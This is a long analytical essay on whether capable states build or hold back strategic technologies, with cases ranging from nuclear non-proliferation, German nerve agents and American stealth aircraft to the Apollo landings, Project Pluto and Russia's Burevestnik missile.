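Many of those states had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. A member may leave on three months' notice. Fifty-seven states had joined by the end of 1970, and the total has since grown to 191. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

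The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets a common rule for the states without nuclear weapons, but it is unequal because five members keep theirs. It makes holding back less risky, because a government that gives up the bomb gets some assurance that its neighbours have done the same. It is hard to say how much the treaty has achieved. Squassoni writes that most observers give it the pivotal role. Hymans gives it less credit, because inspections were feeble until the early 1990s and the states that broke the rules were already failing by then.

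Statistical studies have tried to separate the treaty's effect from other causes. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divided the path to a weapon into three stages and used hazard models, which estimate a state's chance of taking the next step in a given year if it has not yet taken it. Military disputes and lasting rivalries raised the chance, and a great-power ally lowered it. Rising income raised the chance in poor countries but mattered less in richer ones.

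Jo and Gartzke's 2007 study found that states with more of the necessary industry and expertise were much more likely to start a programme. This doesn't support the technological imperative, because those states could still have been unlikely to start one. Jo and Gartzke also concluded that the spread of nuclear knowledge had outweighed the restraining effect of the treaty. But Sagan points out that they didn't measure knowledge. They used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938 instead, so their result shows only that something changed over time.

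Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear power leads to weapons. *Spreading Temptation* examined more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) replies that a power programme also makes a secret weapons project easier to detect and allows outsiders to cut off supplies such as fuel.

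Research on regime type followed a similar course. Many studies found that it made little difference to whether a state sought nuclear weapons. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) then separated dictators who rule alone from those constrained by a party or an army, and found that the first group was considerably more likely to pursue the bomb.

These findings are weaker than they look. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2015), by the political scientist Mark Bell, tested 31 variables that earlier studies had called important. He checked whether each one still mattered when he changed which others were in the model, and whether models fitted to some cases could predict the rest. Only a minority of the variables explained the record well, and even fewer helped with prediction. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* adds that there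 are few cases and that the start and end dates of many programmes are uncertain. Governments also choose whether to join the treaty, so if those that never wanted a bomb are the most eager to sign, members will build fewer bombs even if the treaty does nothing.

So the statistics can give stronger support to Meyer's finding that capability is not enough than to any account of what else is needed. The individual cases are more useful for answering that second question.

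### Sweden decides against it

Swedish defence researchers began studying the atomic bomb within weeks of Hiroshima. Sweden had uranium in its shale, good physicists and an advanced arms industry, and it planned heavy-water reactors that could have made plutonium as well as heat and electricity. In 1954 the supreme commander publicly argued for nuclear weapons. Sweden was neutral and close to the Soviet Union, so it had an obvious reason to want them.

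Sweden's governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb. In 1958 the government postponed the decision, keeping the option of building one later. It allowed research into protecting the country from nuclear weapons, and some of that research would also have helped to design one.

While Sweden's politicians waited, the military case for nuclear weapons weakened. A nuclear force would have competed for money with aircraft and other conventional weapons, and the air force was about to pay for an expensive new fighter. Strategists also came to doubt that a small arsenal would make Sweden safer, since it might give the Soviet Union a reason to strike first. They expected any attack on Sweden to be part of a larger European war in which the United States would already be fighting. By the mid-1960s the commanders had largely lost interest, and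 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

Sweden's decision is a better example of holding back than Germany's in 1942, because Sweden was at peace and had decades in which to finish. But its leaders had concluded that the weapon was not worth acquiring, much as Nixon's advisers did about biological weapons. Sweden's planners had also quietly prepared to receive Western help, although the country belonged to no alliance.

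### South Korea and Taiwan give way to an ally

In 1970 the United States told South Korea that it would withdraw about 20,000 troops. President Park Chung-hee feared that the Americans might eventually leave altogether and soon began a secret weapons programme. He arranged to buy a plant from France that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel.

After India's 1974 nuclear test, American officials examined such purchases more closely. They warned Seoul that it could lose financing for a nuclear power station and that the whole security relationship was at stake. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant early the next year. Park had wanted a bomb in case the United States stopped protecting South Korea, but continuing the programme would have made that more likely.

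*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) offers an explanation that fits South Korea. It classifies potential nuclear states by the threat they face, their strength relative to their enemies and the protection they get from allies. A state wants a bomb if it faces a serious threat and its allies don't fully protect it. But without an ally, a weak state can hardly survive the years before the bomb is ready. An ally therefore has great influence over such a state.

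The United States had to pressure Taiwan twice to end its nuclear weapons program. Taiwan began work after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and promised under American pressure in the 1970s to stop, but then resumed in secret. In January 1988, Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been reporting to the CIA, left for the United States. The United States then made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

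Neither government stopped because it had lost interest in the bomb. Their cases show that a determined patron can keep a capable state from building nuclear weapons, but only if the patron keeps monitoring that state.

### South Africa builds six and takes them apart

South Africa had its own uranium and developed its own way of enriching it. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, and the superpowers pressed Pretoria not to use it. South Africa continued its weapons program in secret and eventually had six bombs. Its leaders were isolated because of apartheid and worried about Cuban and Soviet support for their enemies in Angola. They planned to reveal the weapons if the situation became desperate, hoping to frighten Western governments into helping.

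By the time F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. He ordered the country's nuclear weapons dismantled. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. In March 1993 it publicly disclosed what it had done, and inspectors checked its account.

De Klerk said that the threat had gone and that the weapons stood in the way of South Africa's return to the international community. Critics suspect that his government also did not want a future black-majority government to inherit them. The two motives are compatible, and both are specific to South Africa in 1989. Still, no ally offered nuclear protection in exchange, and the state already had the weapons, so premise 1 had come true and was then undone. The reversal was incomplete, since Sagan notes that South Africa still held 450 to 600 kilograms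 of highly enriched uranium under inspection in 2002 and so could have rebuilt the weapons much faster than it first built them.

### Holding back when others already have the bomb

All of these governments made their decisions in a world that already had nuclear weapons. Japan and West Germany could rely on American nuclear protection, and the United States could punish South Korea for seeking its own weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), introducing a set of newer studies, report that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build. So we cannot infer from these cases how many states would have built the bomb if the United States had abstained in 1945. They show that a capable state's chance of building is well below one, but not that the first builder could safely have held back.

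The objection does not explain every case. Egypt fought several wars against a neighbour that had probably acquired nuclear weapons, and had no nuclear guarantee, yet it never made a serious effort to match them. Argentina and Brazil each ran secret enrichment programmes, then agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote the Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s as saying that a bomb "would be stupid" because Brazil had no threats. (Such statements need some caution. His navy was developing centrifuges at the time, and the same book quotes Pakistan's Zulfikar Ali Bhutto disclaiming a nuclear programme, conditionally, in 1974, two years after he had started one.)

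Existing arsenals can also give other states a reason to build their own. India built nuclear weapons after China did, and Pakistan built them after India. Without a first builder, many states would have had less protection but also fewer nuclear enemies, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. Hymans points out that tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea did not set off the wave of imitation many people expected, although Japan and South Korea, two of the states most likely to imitate North Korea, had American protection.

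The low rate of building is also limited comfort because the inevitability argument holds if even one other state builds. If twenty capable states each had an independent 10% chance of building, the chance that at least one would build is 88%. With two capable states it is 19%. The number of capable states was small in 1945, which ought to favour holding back, but an average that includes Belgium and Canada is a poor guide to what Stalin would have done. For a leader deciding whether to build first, the intentions of the two or three nearest rivals matter far more than the behaviour of capable states in general.

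### The position in 2026

Doubts about American protection have revived debate over nuclear weapons in several allied countries. Polls in South Korea regularly find that around 70% or more of the public want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, though the government remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Europe, Emmanuel Macron offered in March 2025 to discuss extending French nuclear protection to other countries, and Poland's prime minister said that his country should look at its nuclear options. Most of the European debate is about replacing American protection with another country's, which fits the view that these states held back partly because they were protected.

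Iran is the hardest current case for the treaty. It had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The bombing destroyed equipment, but it also gave Iranians who want a bomb a new argument, since North Korea has nuclear weapons and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites.

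## Nerve agents and stealth aircraft, each held by one state

Most of the states that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. A technology can also stay with one state because its rivals can't make it, either because they don't know it exists or because they know about it but lack the skill. Only Germany had highly lethal nerve agents until 1945, because no other government knew about them. Only the United States could build stealth combat aircraft for more than thirty years, although a Moscow publisher had printed an important part of the theory in 1962.

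### An accident in pesticide research

Nerve agents are poisons that stop the body from controlling its muscles, including those used for breathing. In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides when he made a substance that was also extremely poisonous to people. A 1935 ordinance required his company to report the discovery to the war office, according to *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, so the government would decide what happened next.

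The head of the army's gas protection laboratory immediately saw the military use of the substance, which the Germans called tabun (von Hippel, 2022). Two years later Schrader found a second agent, sarin, which was about ten times as toxic. In 1939 the high command ordered Otto Ambros, another IG Farben chemist, to build a tabun factory, which started operating in 1942 at Dyhernfurth, now Brzeg Dolny in Poland. Concentration camp prisoners were forced to fill the bombs and shells, according to WW2 Aerial Recon Studies' *The Dyhernfurth Chemical Weapons Plant, Poland*. Germany produced at least 12,000 tons of tabun during the war but only 60 tons of sarin, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*.

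More than five years passed between the discovery and the first production. A rival that knew what to look for could have caught up in that time.

### Why the Allies missed it

The Allies had plenty of chemists and factories. By the 1930s the Soviet chemical weapons programme had caught up with those of other industrial powers, according to NTI's *Russia Chemical Overview*, and during the war thirty Soviet plants made mustard gas, according to FAS's *Chemical Weapons*. Britain and the United States also had large programmes. But none of the three knew that a poison of this kind could be as deadly as tabun.

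Other states had little chance of learning about Schrader's nerve agent from open sources. His discovery went straight from a company laboratory to the army, and the patent was secret, whereas physicists everywhere read about nuclear fission in 1939. Because he found the substance by accident, foreign intelligence services also had no earlier weapons research to follow.

Britain came fairly close. The British chemist Bernard Saunders made a compound from the same family of poisons that could also disable or kill. It was first described in 1941, and the government studied it as a possible weapon. But British scientists apparently did not suspect that the Germans had found much stronger agents in that family.

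In June 1942, *Nerve Gas* (1942), an item in the US War Department's intelligence bulletin Tactical and Technical Trends, relayed unconfirmed reports that the Germans had used a "Nerve Gas" in Russia. It added that American chemists knew of no practicable agent with the properties described, but that the rumours were persistent enough for investigations to continue. The Germans had not used nerve agents in Russia, and there is no proof that the rumours had anything to do with tabun. Still, the chemists judged what Germany could make by what they knew how to make themselves. British and American intelligence had other opportunities to identify the German agents but misread the evidence, largely because they assumed that their own countries led the field.

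The Allies made the opposite mistake about the atomic bomb. Because they understood the physics, they imagined a large German bomb programme that did not exist. They had failed to imagine Germany's nerve agent programme because they didn't know how deadly such agents could be. In both cases they relied too much on their own knowledge to estimate what a rival was doing.

### What Ambros told Hitler

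German leaders were mistaken about the Allies too. Ambros later told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal about a conference on poison gas at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia on 15 May 1943. He said he had reported there that output of most gases was less than half of what the general staff wanted. Hitler asked what the other side was doing, and Ambros said that some countries could probably make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler answered that Germany had tabun and said, "In this we have a monopoly."

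Hitler was right that only Germany had tabun, but Ambros contradicted him. Ambros said he had good reason to assume that other countries knew about it, because it had been publicised as early as 1902 and sarin had appeared in patents. He testified to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that he also told Hitler that if Germany used the agents, other countries would "very shortly" be able to imitate them and make far more.

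American journals had stopped publishing work that seemed related to nerve agents, and von Hippel suggests that Ambros wrongly took this as a sign that the Americans might be hiding nerve agents of their own. The censors were in fact protecting DDT, an insecticide that the Germans already knew about. Georgii Flerov had made the same kind of inference about American fission research in 1942, and he was right. The University of Birmingham's *Nerve gas* gives a simpler explanation, which is that the Germans knew the principles behind nerve agents were common knowledge and assumed that the Allies had applied them too.

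Frank Dinan, a chemistry professor, thinks Ambros lied. HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* reports that Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. He also argues that Ambros, who sat on IG Farben's board, must have known the patent was secret. Dinan believes Albert Speer, the armaments minister, opposed gas warfare and brought Ambros along to help talk Hitler out of it.

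The trouble with this theory is that Ambros never claimed to have deceived Hitler, even at Nuremberg, where he was on trial and the claim might have helped him. He insisted that his advice had been objective. He may have feared that admitting one lie would make the rest of his testimony less believable, but his insistence is some evidence that the mistake was honest.

His prediction that others would copy the agents was more reasonable than his claim that they already had them. If Germany had used nerve agents, the Allies would have had casualties to examine and unexploded shells to take apart. They would probably have identified the substance fairly soon. Making it in quantity would have taken longer, since Germany had needed about three years to get a factory running.

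It's unclear how much Ambros's advice mattered. *Weapons of Fear*, a Wilson Quarterly review of Jonathan Tucker's history of chemical warfare, attributes Hitler's restraint to fear of Allied retaliation. Only Germany had nerve agents, the deadliest gases, but the Allies had plenty of other gases and more aircraft to drop them from. In May 1942 Churchill had threatened to use gas against military targets across Germany if the Germans used it against the Soviet Union, and Allied bombers were already straining German industry and supply lines. Ambros thought Hitler did not want to use gas, although Joseph Goebbels, Martin Bormann and Robert Ley did, and the supporters of gas warfare tried again in August 1944.

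Fear of a German atomic bomb had led the Allies to build their own. Germany had already built nerve agents, but its belief that the Allies had them too, or soon would, gave it a reason not to use them.

### How fast the others followed

In April 1945 the British found nerve gas shells at Raubkammer, a German testing range. *British Exploitation of German Science and Technology from War to Post-War, 1943-1948* (Hall, 2016) reports that scientists at Porton Down, the British chemical warfare establishment, first judged the substance about as potent as Saunders's compound, which was by then obsolescent as a weapon. The German agent was up to ten times more dangerous, and they realised their mistake within days.

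About two weeks after the find, fourteen British experts, four Americans and a Canadian went to the range. They spent six weeks examining equipment, documents and witnesses, and wrote a 482-page report. A second British group stayed for three months that summer and studied 26 field trials, many of which German technicians carried out while the British watched. Hall concludes that this work put the German agents into British and American arsenals within months.

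By early February 1945, the Red Army had overrun Dyhernfurth, where the Germans had made tabun, though German troops fought their way back to destroy the stocks. HistoryNet quotes Dinan as saying that the Soviets were astonished by what they found.

None of the three began large-scale production right away. The United States made more than 16,000 tons of sarin in the 1950s, and FAS dates the start of industrial sarin production in the Soviet Union to 1958 or 1959. The follower gap was about three years if the capability means having usable weapons, counting from the first German production in 1942 to the Allied captures of 1945. Measured by industrial-scale production, it was around a decade for the United States and sixteen years for the Soviet Union. Some of that delay was probably because the atomic bomb had made chemical weapons a lower priority.

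We can't infer from either figure how long nerve agents would have taken to appear if Germany had never developed them, because the followers learned about the strongest agents from Germany. The best clue comes from later pesticide research. After the war, chemists at a subsidiary of the British company ICI repeated Schrader's accident by developing a pesticide that proved too toxic to keep on sale. Porton Down took up the research, and in 1952, sixteen years after Schrader's discovery, Britain had the first of a new and highly potent class of nerve agents, according to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*.

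This suggests that someone would eventually have found equally deadly agents without him, perhaps in the 1950s. But the evidence is imperfect, because by then British scientists had studied the German work and knew that a pesticide could lead to a weapon. Saunders's work is better evidence that chemists elsewhere were moving in the same direction, because he made his compound before the capture, although it had not given Britain an equal weapon by 1945.

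Over time, more actors became able to make nerve agents. Iraq produced about 1,000 tons of them during its war with Iran in the 1980s.

### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

Radar detects an aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up those that bounce back. An object's radar cross section is a measure of how large it appears to radar. A stealth aircraft has a small cross section, mainly because its shape deflects most of the waves away from the radar, and partly because its surface absorbs some of them. To design such a shape, engineers need to predict its cross section, or else build and measure one model after another.

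Edges make the prediction hard. Radar waves create electric currents on a metal surface, and those currents send waves back out. The older method, physical optics, calculates the currents on each part of the surface as if it belonged to a large smooth sheet. This works reasonably well in the middle of a wing but poorly near its edge, where the surface stops. In *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, Ufimtsev (1962) worked out a correction for the extra currents near edges. Engineers could add this correction to the physical optics result and get a much more accurate total.

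Pyotr Ufimtsev was a physicist at a Moscow radio engineering institute. His book was openly available, and the US Air Force translated it in 1971. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the American aircraft maker Lockheed, found the translation and took it to Ben Rich at the Skunk Works, the company's advanced projects division. Rich recalled Overholser telling him that "this guy has shown us how to accurately calculate radar cross sections" (quoted in Greenspun, *History of Stealth Aircraft*, 2016). IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* also describes Ufimtsev's theory as central to Lockheed's design methods.

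Lockheed's engineers used a computer to predict the radar cross section of shapes made of flat panels. Curved surfaces required far more calculation than the computers of the mid-1970s could easily manage, so the first stealth aircraft had flat, angled surfaces. A small demonstrator called Have Blue flew in December 1977. The F-117, the attack aircraft that followed it, became operational in October 1983.

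#### Why the Soviets did not use it

The Soviet military thought Ufimtsev's work had no use in weapons and so allowed its publication, according to MiGFlug's *The Soviet Scientist Who Accidentally Gave America Stealth*. A blog post from a company that sells fighter jet flights is weak evidence about Soviet decisions. But the claim fits the book's publication, since Soviet censors would hardly have released a theory they expected to shape secret aircraft.

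They had some excuse, because the theory predicts how much radar energy a given shape sends back, but not how to make it fly. The F-117's panels were bad for its aerodynamics, and the pilot needed computers to keep the aircraft stable. In 1962, aircraft designers in any country would have struggled to do the calculations for a whole aircraft, let alone build one based on the results.

The Soviet Union probably also had less reason to try. It had invested heavily in radar and anti-aircraft missiles, which American aircraft would have had to get past in a war, so the Americans had more to gain from an aircraft that radar could barely see.

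### A gap of about 34 years

The follower gap depends on which aircraft count as comparable. A reasonable test is whether a state has built and put into service a crewed combat aircraft designed from the start to have a small radar cross section. This excludes older designs with a few stealth features, and allies that bought their aircraft from the United States. China met the test with the J-20 in September 2017. Russia's air force received its first production Su-57 in December 2020.

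| Milestone | United States | China's J-20 | Russia's Su-57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of a stealth demonstrator or prototype | December 1977 (Have Blue) | January 2011, 33 years later | January 2010, 32 years later |
| First stealth combat aircraft in service | October 1983 (F-117) | September 2017, almost 34 years later | December 2020, 37 years later |
| First stealth fighter in service | December 2005 (F-22) | September 2017, almost 12 years later | December 2020, 15 years later |

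The F-117 was an attack aircraft that could not fight other aircraft, while the J-20 and Su-57 are fighters. The last row is therefore the relevant one for who could build a stealth fighter. But the United States was the only country with a usable stealth aircraft of any kind for about 34 years. Western analysts often doubt that the Su-57 is as hard to detect as American stealth aircraft. If they are right, Russia has not yet caught up.

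Secrecy about the F-117's existence explains only the first few years of the American monopoly on stealth aircraft. The American government revealed the aircraft in November 1988, and its bombing of Baghdad was televised in 1991, so rivals knew that a stealth aircraft could work. In March 1999 Serbian forces shot one down and kept the wreckage. Even so, China's J-20 stealth fighter did not enter service until 2017, eighteen years later.

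Other secrets mattered for longer. The United States did not publish its design software, radar measurements or coating recipes, though some of this leaked. In 2010 an American court convicted Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber, of helping China design a stealthy exhaust nozzle for a cruise missile.

A rival with all of those secrets would still have had to make the aircraft. Designers needed powerful computers to predict the radar return of curved shapes, and test ranges to check the predictions. Factories had to fit panels together precisely, because a small gap or a raised fastener can reflect radar waves. Maintenance crews had to keep the coatings in good condition despite rain and heat. People learn much of this through trial and error, and the Americans had been doing it since the 1970s.

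Stealth was also expensive. The United States built only 21 B-2 bombers, at about $2 billion each, including development.

That expense makes the 34-year gap harder to interpret. Russia had little money for new aircraft after the Soviet Union collapsed, and China was still poor in the 1980s, so neither made a full effort for most of the period. China seems to have begun serious work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, so it probably needed roughly twenty years, while the Americans took less than ten to reach the F-117. The technology was therefore hard to copy even for a state that was trying, but perhaps a third or more of the gap arose because rivals were poor or had other priorities.

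### Secret knowledge and hard-to-copy skill

Germany's monopoly on nerve agents depended on other countries' ignorance. Porton Down opened in 1916, according to Dstl, the British defence laboratory, so by 1945 it had almost thirty years of experience with poison gas. Its scientists had the staff, equipment and test ranges, and lacked only the discovery of the agents themselves. They found one in a captured shell, and within days Germany's lead in knowledge was gone.

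Ufimtsev's book was much less useful to its readers. A Soviet engineer in 1975 could read everything that Overholser had read, but to build a stealth aircraft he would also have needed better computers, a new kind of factory, a great deal of money and a government that wanted the result. No single document could have supplied all of that. One company's current monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines is of this second type.

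The two types of monopoly also end differently. A state whose lead depends on a secret can lose that lead suddenly, and may not know whether it still has it. In 1943 Germany's chief expert on nerve agents believed that Germany had never had a monopoly. A lead based on skill tends to shrink slowly and visibly. China's prototype flew in public more than six years before the aircraft entered service, which gave the Americans time to prepare.

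The division isn't exact. Making nerve agents in bulk also took skill, which helps explain why possession came so much sooner than production. American secrecy about coatings and measurements surely added some years to the stealth gap.

### Would a rival have built it about as soon?

Premise 2 of the inevitability argument, that a rival would build the technology about as soon, was probably false for nerve agents as deadly as tabun. Britain studied Saunders's compound as a weapon from 1941, but by 1945 this work had produced nothing as strong. If the German government had filed Schrader's report away and built no factory, the world would probably have gone without weapons of that strength until at least the late 1940s, and perhaps well into the 1950s, though the British work makes this less certain. Germany's programme also led other states to build nerve agents, since the British, American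 and Soviet programmes all drew on what it had made. But a German official in 1939 could not have known how far behind his rivals were, and Ambros, who knew more than almost anyone, still misjudged this in 1943.

The premise that someone else will build it was wrong for decades in the case of stealth aircraft, even though rivals had the theory first and later had public proof that the aircraft worked. If the United States had held back, rivals would probably have taken at least as long, because Chinese and Russian designers would have had no American example to learn from.

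But a long follower gap also makes a technology more attractive to build. In 1977, an American official who correctly expected a lead of several decades over the Soviets in stealth aircraft would have had a much stronger reason to go ahead than one who expected a lead of at most two years. So when premise 2 is false, a government can no longer say that holding back would achieve nothing, but it also has more to lose by holding back.

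## The crewed Moon landing and the nuclear-powered missile

China and Russia took decades to match American stealth aircraft, partly because the work was hard. Capable states have also left some technologies alone long after someone showed that they worked. American astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has landed there since. In 1964 the United States ran a full-size reactor engine for a nuclear-powered missile, then cancelled the project within weeks. Russia now says it has flown a missile of this kind, and both the United States and China plan to land people on the Moon by 2030.

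### The race to the Moon

On 25 May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. The Apollo programme, which achieved this, cost about $25.8 billion by 1973, or roughly $260 billion in 2020 dollars. NASA, the American space agency, received about 4.4% of federal spending at its peak in 1966. More than half of that, or around 2.5% of federal spending, went to Apollo.

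Kennedy thought he was in a race to the Moon, but the Soviet leaders had not yet decided to attempt a crewed landing. They approved work on a very large rocket, the N1, in 1960, but ordered a landing only in August 1964, after watching Apollo grow for three years. The rival Soviet landing programme was therefore a response to Apollo.

The Soviet Moon program started late, had less money than Apollo, and was hampered by quarrels between its designers. Its leader, Sergei Korolev, could not agree on propellants with Valentin Glushko, the country's foremost engine designer. Korolev turned instead to an aircraft-engine bureau that could supply only fairly small engines, so the N1 rocket needed thirty of them in its first stage. His engineers never fired the complete first stage on the ground, so they discovered its faults in flight.

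| N1 launch | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | A fire broke out near the engines, and the control system shut them all down after about 69 seconds |
| 3 July 1969 | An engine exploded just after lift-off, and the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad |
| 27 June 1971 | The rocket rolled out of control, and its engines shut down after about 51 seconds |
| 23 November 1972 | The first stage failed after about 107 seconds, shortly before it was due to separate |

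None of the four N1 launches carried a crew, and the second failed seventeen days before Apollo 11 landed. In May 1974 Glushko took over the late Korolev's bureau and halted the N1, although its engineers had two more rockets nearly ready and expected improved engines to fix the worst problems. The government formally ended the programme in 1976. For years Soviet officials denied that they had ever tried to race the Americans to the Moon.

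The bombing of Hiroshima had turned a small Soviet bomb project into a crash programme, and a Soviet bomb could deter an American one even though it came second. Apollo 11 took away much of the reason for a Soviet Moon landing, because the Americans would still have been first if the Soviets had landed in 1975.

### Why nobody went back

The American government had wanted mainly to beat the Soviet Union. In a meeting he secretly recorded in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA that the country shouldn't otherwise be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space". Once the Americans had won, Congress and the Nixon administration cut NASA's budget and cancelled the last three planned landings. NASA turned to the space shuttle and the Soviets to space stations.

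Scientists could also get Moon rocks more cheaply by sending robots. A Soviet robot brought back lunar soil in 1970, and Chinese robots did so in 2020 and 2024.

The Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept the ability to fly people in space, and China acquired it in 2003. Either could have attempted a landing if it had been willing to spend heavily for ten or fifteen years. The United States could also have tried again, and twice said it would. President George H. W. Bush proposed a return in 1989, but Congress did not fund it, partly because the whole plan, which included Mars, was estimated to cost around $500 billion. President George W. Bush announced another programme in 2004, which Barack Obama moved to cancel in 2010. By then the factories that had made the Apollo rockets had long been closed and many of the engineers had retired, so the earlier landings made a new one only somewhat easier.

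The current American programme, Artemis, aims to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028. According to NASA (2026), four astronauts on the Artemis III mission will first practise docking with test versions of two lunar landers in Earth orbit in 2027. SpaceX and Blue Origin are building the landers, and NASA will not choose between them until testing makes the choice obvious, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) reports that outside experts doubt the 2028 date.

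China plans to land two people on the Moon before 2030. Global Times' *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*, a report in Chinese state media, describes two launches, one for the lander and one for a crew of three, who would meet it in lunar orbit. Both launches would use the Long March 10 rocket (Williams, 2026, *China Unveils Their Plan for a Crewed Moon Landing*). As of November 2026, neither the rocket's verification flight nor the lander's first flight had taken place, according to Global Times' *China to conduct key tests for crewed moon landing*. A smaller related rocket, the Long March 10B, had reached orbit in July.

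If China lands a crew on the Moon in 2029, it will do so sixty years after the United States. Rivalry has also returned as a motive. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in the agency's announcement that the work was urgent because "strategic competitors pursue a permanent presence beyond Earth". Each government now has a reason to avoid coming second, even though the Moon has not become more useful to a single country acting alone.

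### Project Pluto

A ramjet is a jet engine with almost no moving parts. The forward speed of the aircraft forces air into it, burning fuel heats the air, and the hot air rushes out of the back. In Project Pluto, which began in 1957, American engineers set out to heat the air with a nuclear reactor instead. The engine was for a missile that would have flown at treetop height at about three times the speed of sound, dropping hydrogen bombs on one target after another.

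Hecla and Kemp (2026) write in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* that tests of a small engine and a 460-megawatt full-scale one proved the concept viable. They place these tests in Idaho, where engineers had tested nuclear turbojets for aircraft, but the ramjets ran in Nevada. The full-scale engine ran at full power for about five minutes in May 1964, and the government cancelled Pluto on 1 July.

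By 1964 the United States had hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour and which the Soviets could not stop. Pluto's missile would have taken hours. It was hard to test, because a test flight meant flying an unshielded reactor at supersonic speed with no certainty that it would stay on course. Planners considered flying it over the Pacific and sinking it in deep water. In a war, it would have spread radiation and deafening noise over any allied countries on its route. Some officials also thought the missile too provocative, since the Soviets might feel obliged to build their own, and the United States had no defence against such a missile.

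Later writers weigh these reasons differently. Hecla and Kemp say that Pluto was cancelled because Congress saw no well-defined military purpose for it, not because of technical problems. CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* attributes the cancellation to unresolved environmental and safety concerns, and Scientific American's *Here’s How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* says the project was too risky to be worthwhile. These accounts are compatible, because a government will run a grave risk for a weapon it needs but not for one that duplicates what it has. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, lists nuclear ramjet missiles among the weapons that the United States gave up because of risk and treaty commitments. Treaties probably had little effect on Pluto, because the 1963 test ban prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere but not flying reactors.

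Six members of Oppenheimer's committee had raised the same worry about a Soviet copy of the hydrogen bomb. With the missile, the government held back, though partly for other reasons, and no Soviet copy appeared. The Soviet Union had been studying nuclear-powered aircraft since 1955 and started up one of its experimental aircraft reactors in 1974, but neither superpower flew an aircraft powered by a reactor during the Cold War.

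### Burevestnik

In March 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled Burevestnik, a cruise missile that he said had a nuclear engine and almost unlimited range. Russian media date its development to 2001. Hecla and Kemp cite reports of more than a dozen failed launches before 2020, two of which American intelligence described as partial successes. In August 2019 an explosion during the recovery of a test missile killed at least five scientists.

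Russia claims the missile finally made a long flight on 21 October 2025. TASS's *Russia’s Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile covers 8,700-mile distance* quotes Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, as saying it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours under nuclear power.

Norway has confirmed part of this. Its military intelligence chief said Russia had launched the missile from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, according to Radio Canada International's *Norway says Russia launched Burevestnik missile from Novaya Zemlya in Arctic* (2025). In February 2026 the Norwegian Intelligence Service wrote that the missile had nuclear propulsion and had travelled "several thousand kilometres", which is consistent with the Russian figure but much less exact. The distance alone does not prove that a reactor drove the missile, since some cruise missiles that burn ordinary fuel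 can fly several thousand kilometres.

The Barents Observer reported that nobody in Norway measured any radiation after the flight. This is weaker evidence against a nuclear engine than it might seem. Hecla and Kemp calculate that neutrons escaping from the reactor would make the surrounding air radioactive. They estimate that at least 95% of this radioactivity an hour later would come from argon-41, which loses half its radioactivity every 1.8 hours. After a day's drift towards Norway, only about a ten-thousandth of the argon-41 would be left. Radioactive gases leaking from the fuel could last longer, but Hecla and Kemp did not estimate how much would leak.

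The best public evidence for a real reactor comes from the 2019 accident. The Russian weather service reported short-lived fission products in the plume and later deleted the statement. Hecla and Kemp conclude from this and from American intelligence statements that the test missile carried a reactor.

#### What kind of engine

Hecla and Kemp, both at MIT, measured the missile from Russian videos by comparing it with objects of known size in the same factory, including a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck. They estimated that it is 9.5 metres long and flies somewhat below the speed of sound. A ramjet works poorly at that speed, so they almost entirely ruled one out. Their best guess is a nuclear turbojet, which uses a spinning compressor instead of forward speed to squeeze the air before a reactor of about 4 megawatts heats it.

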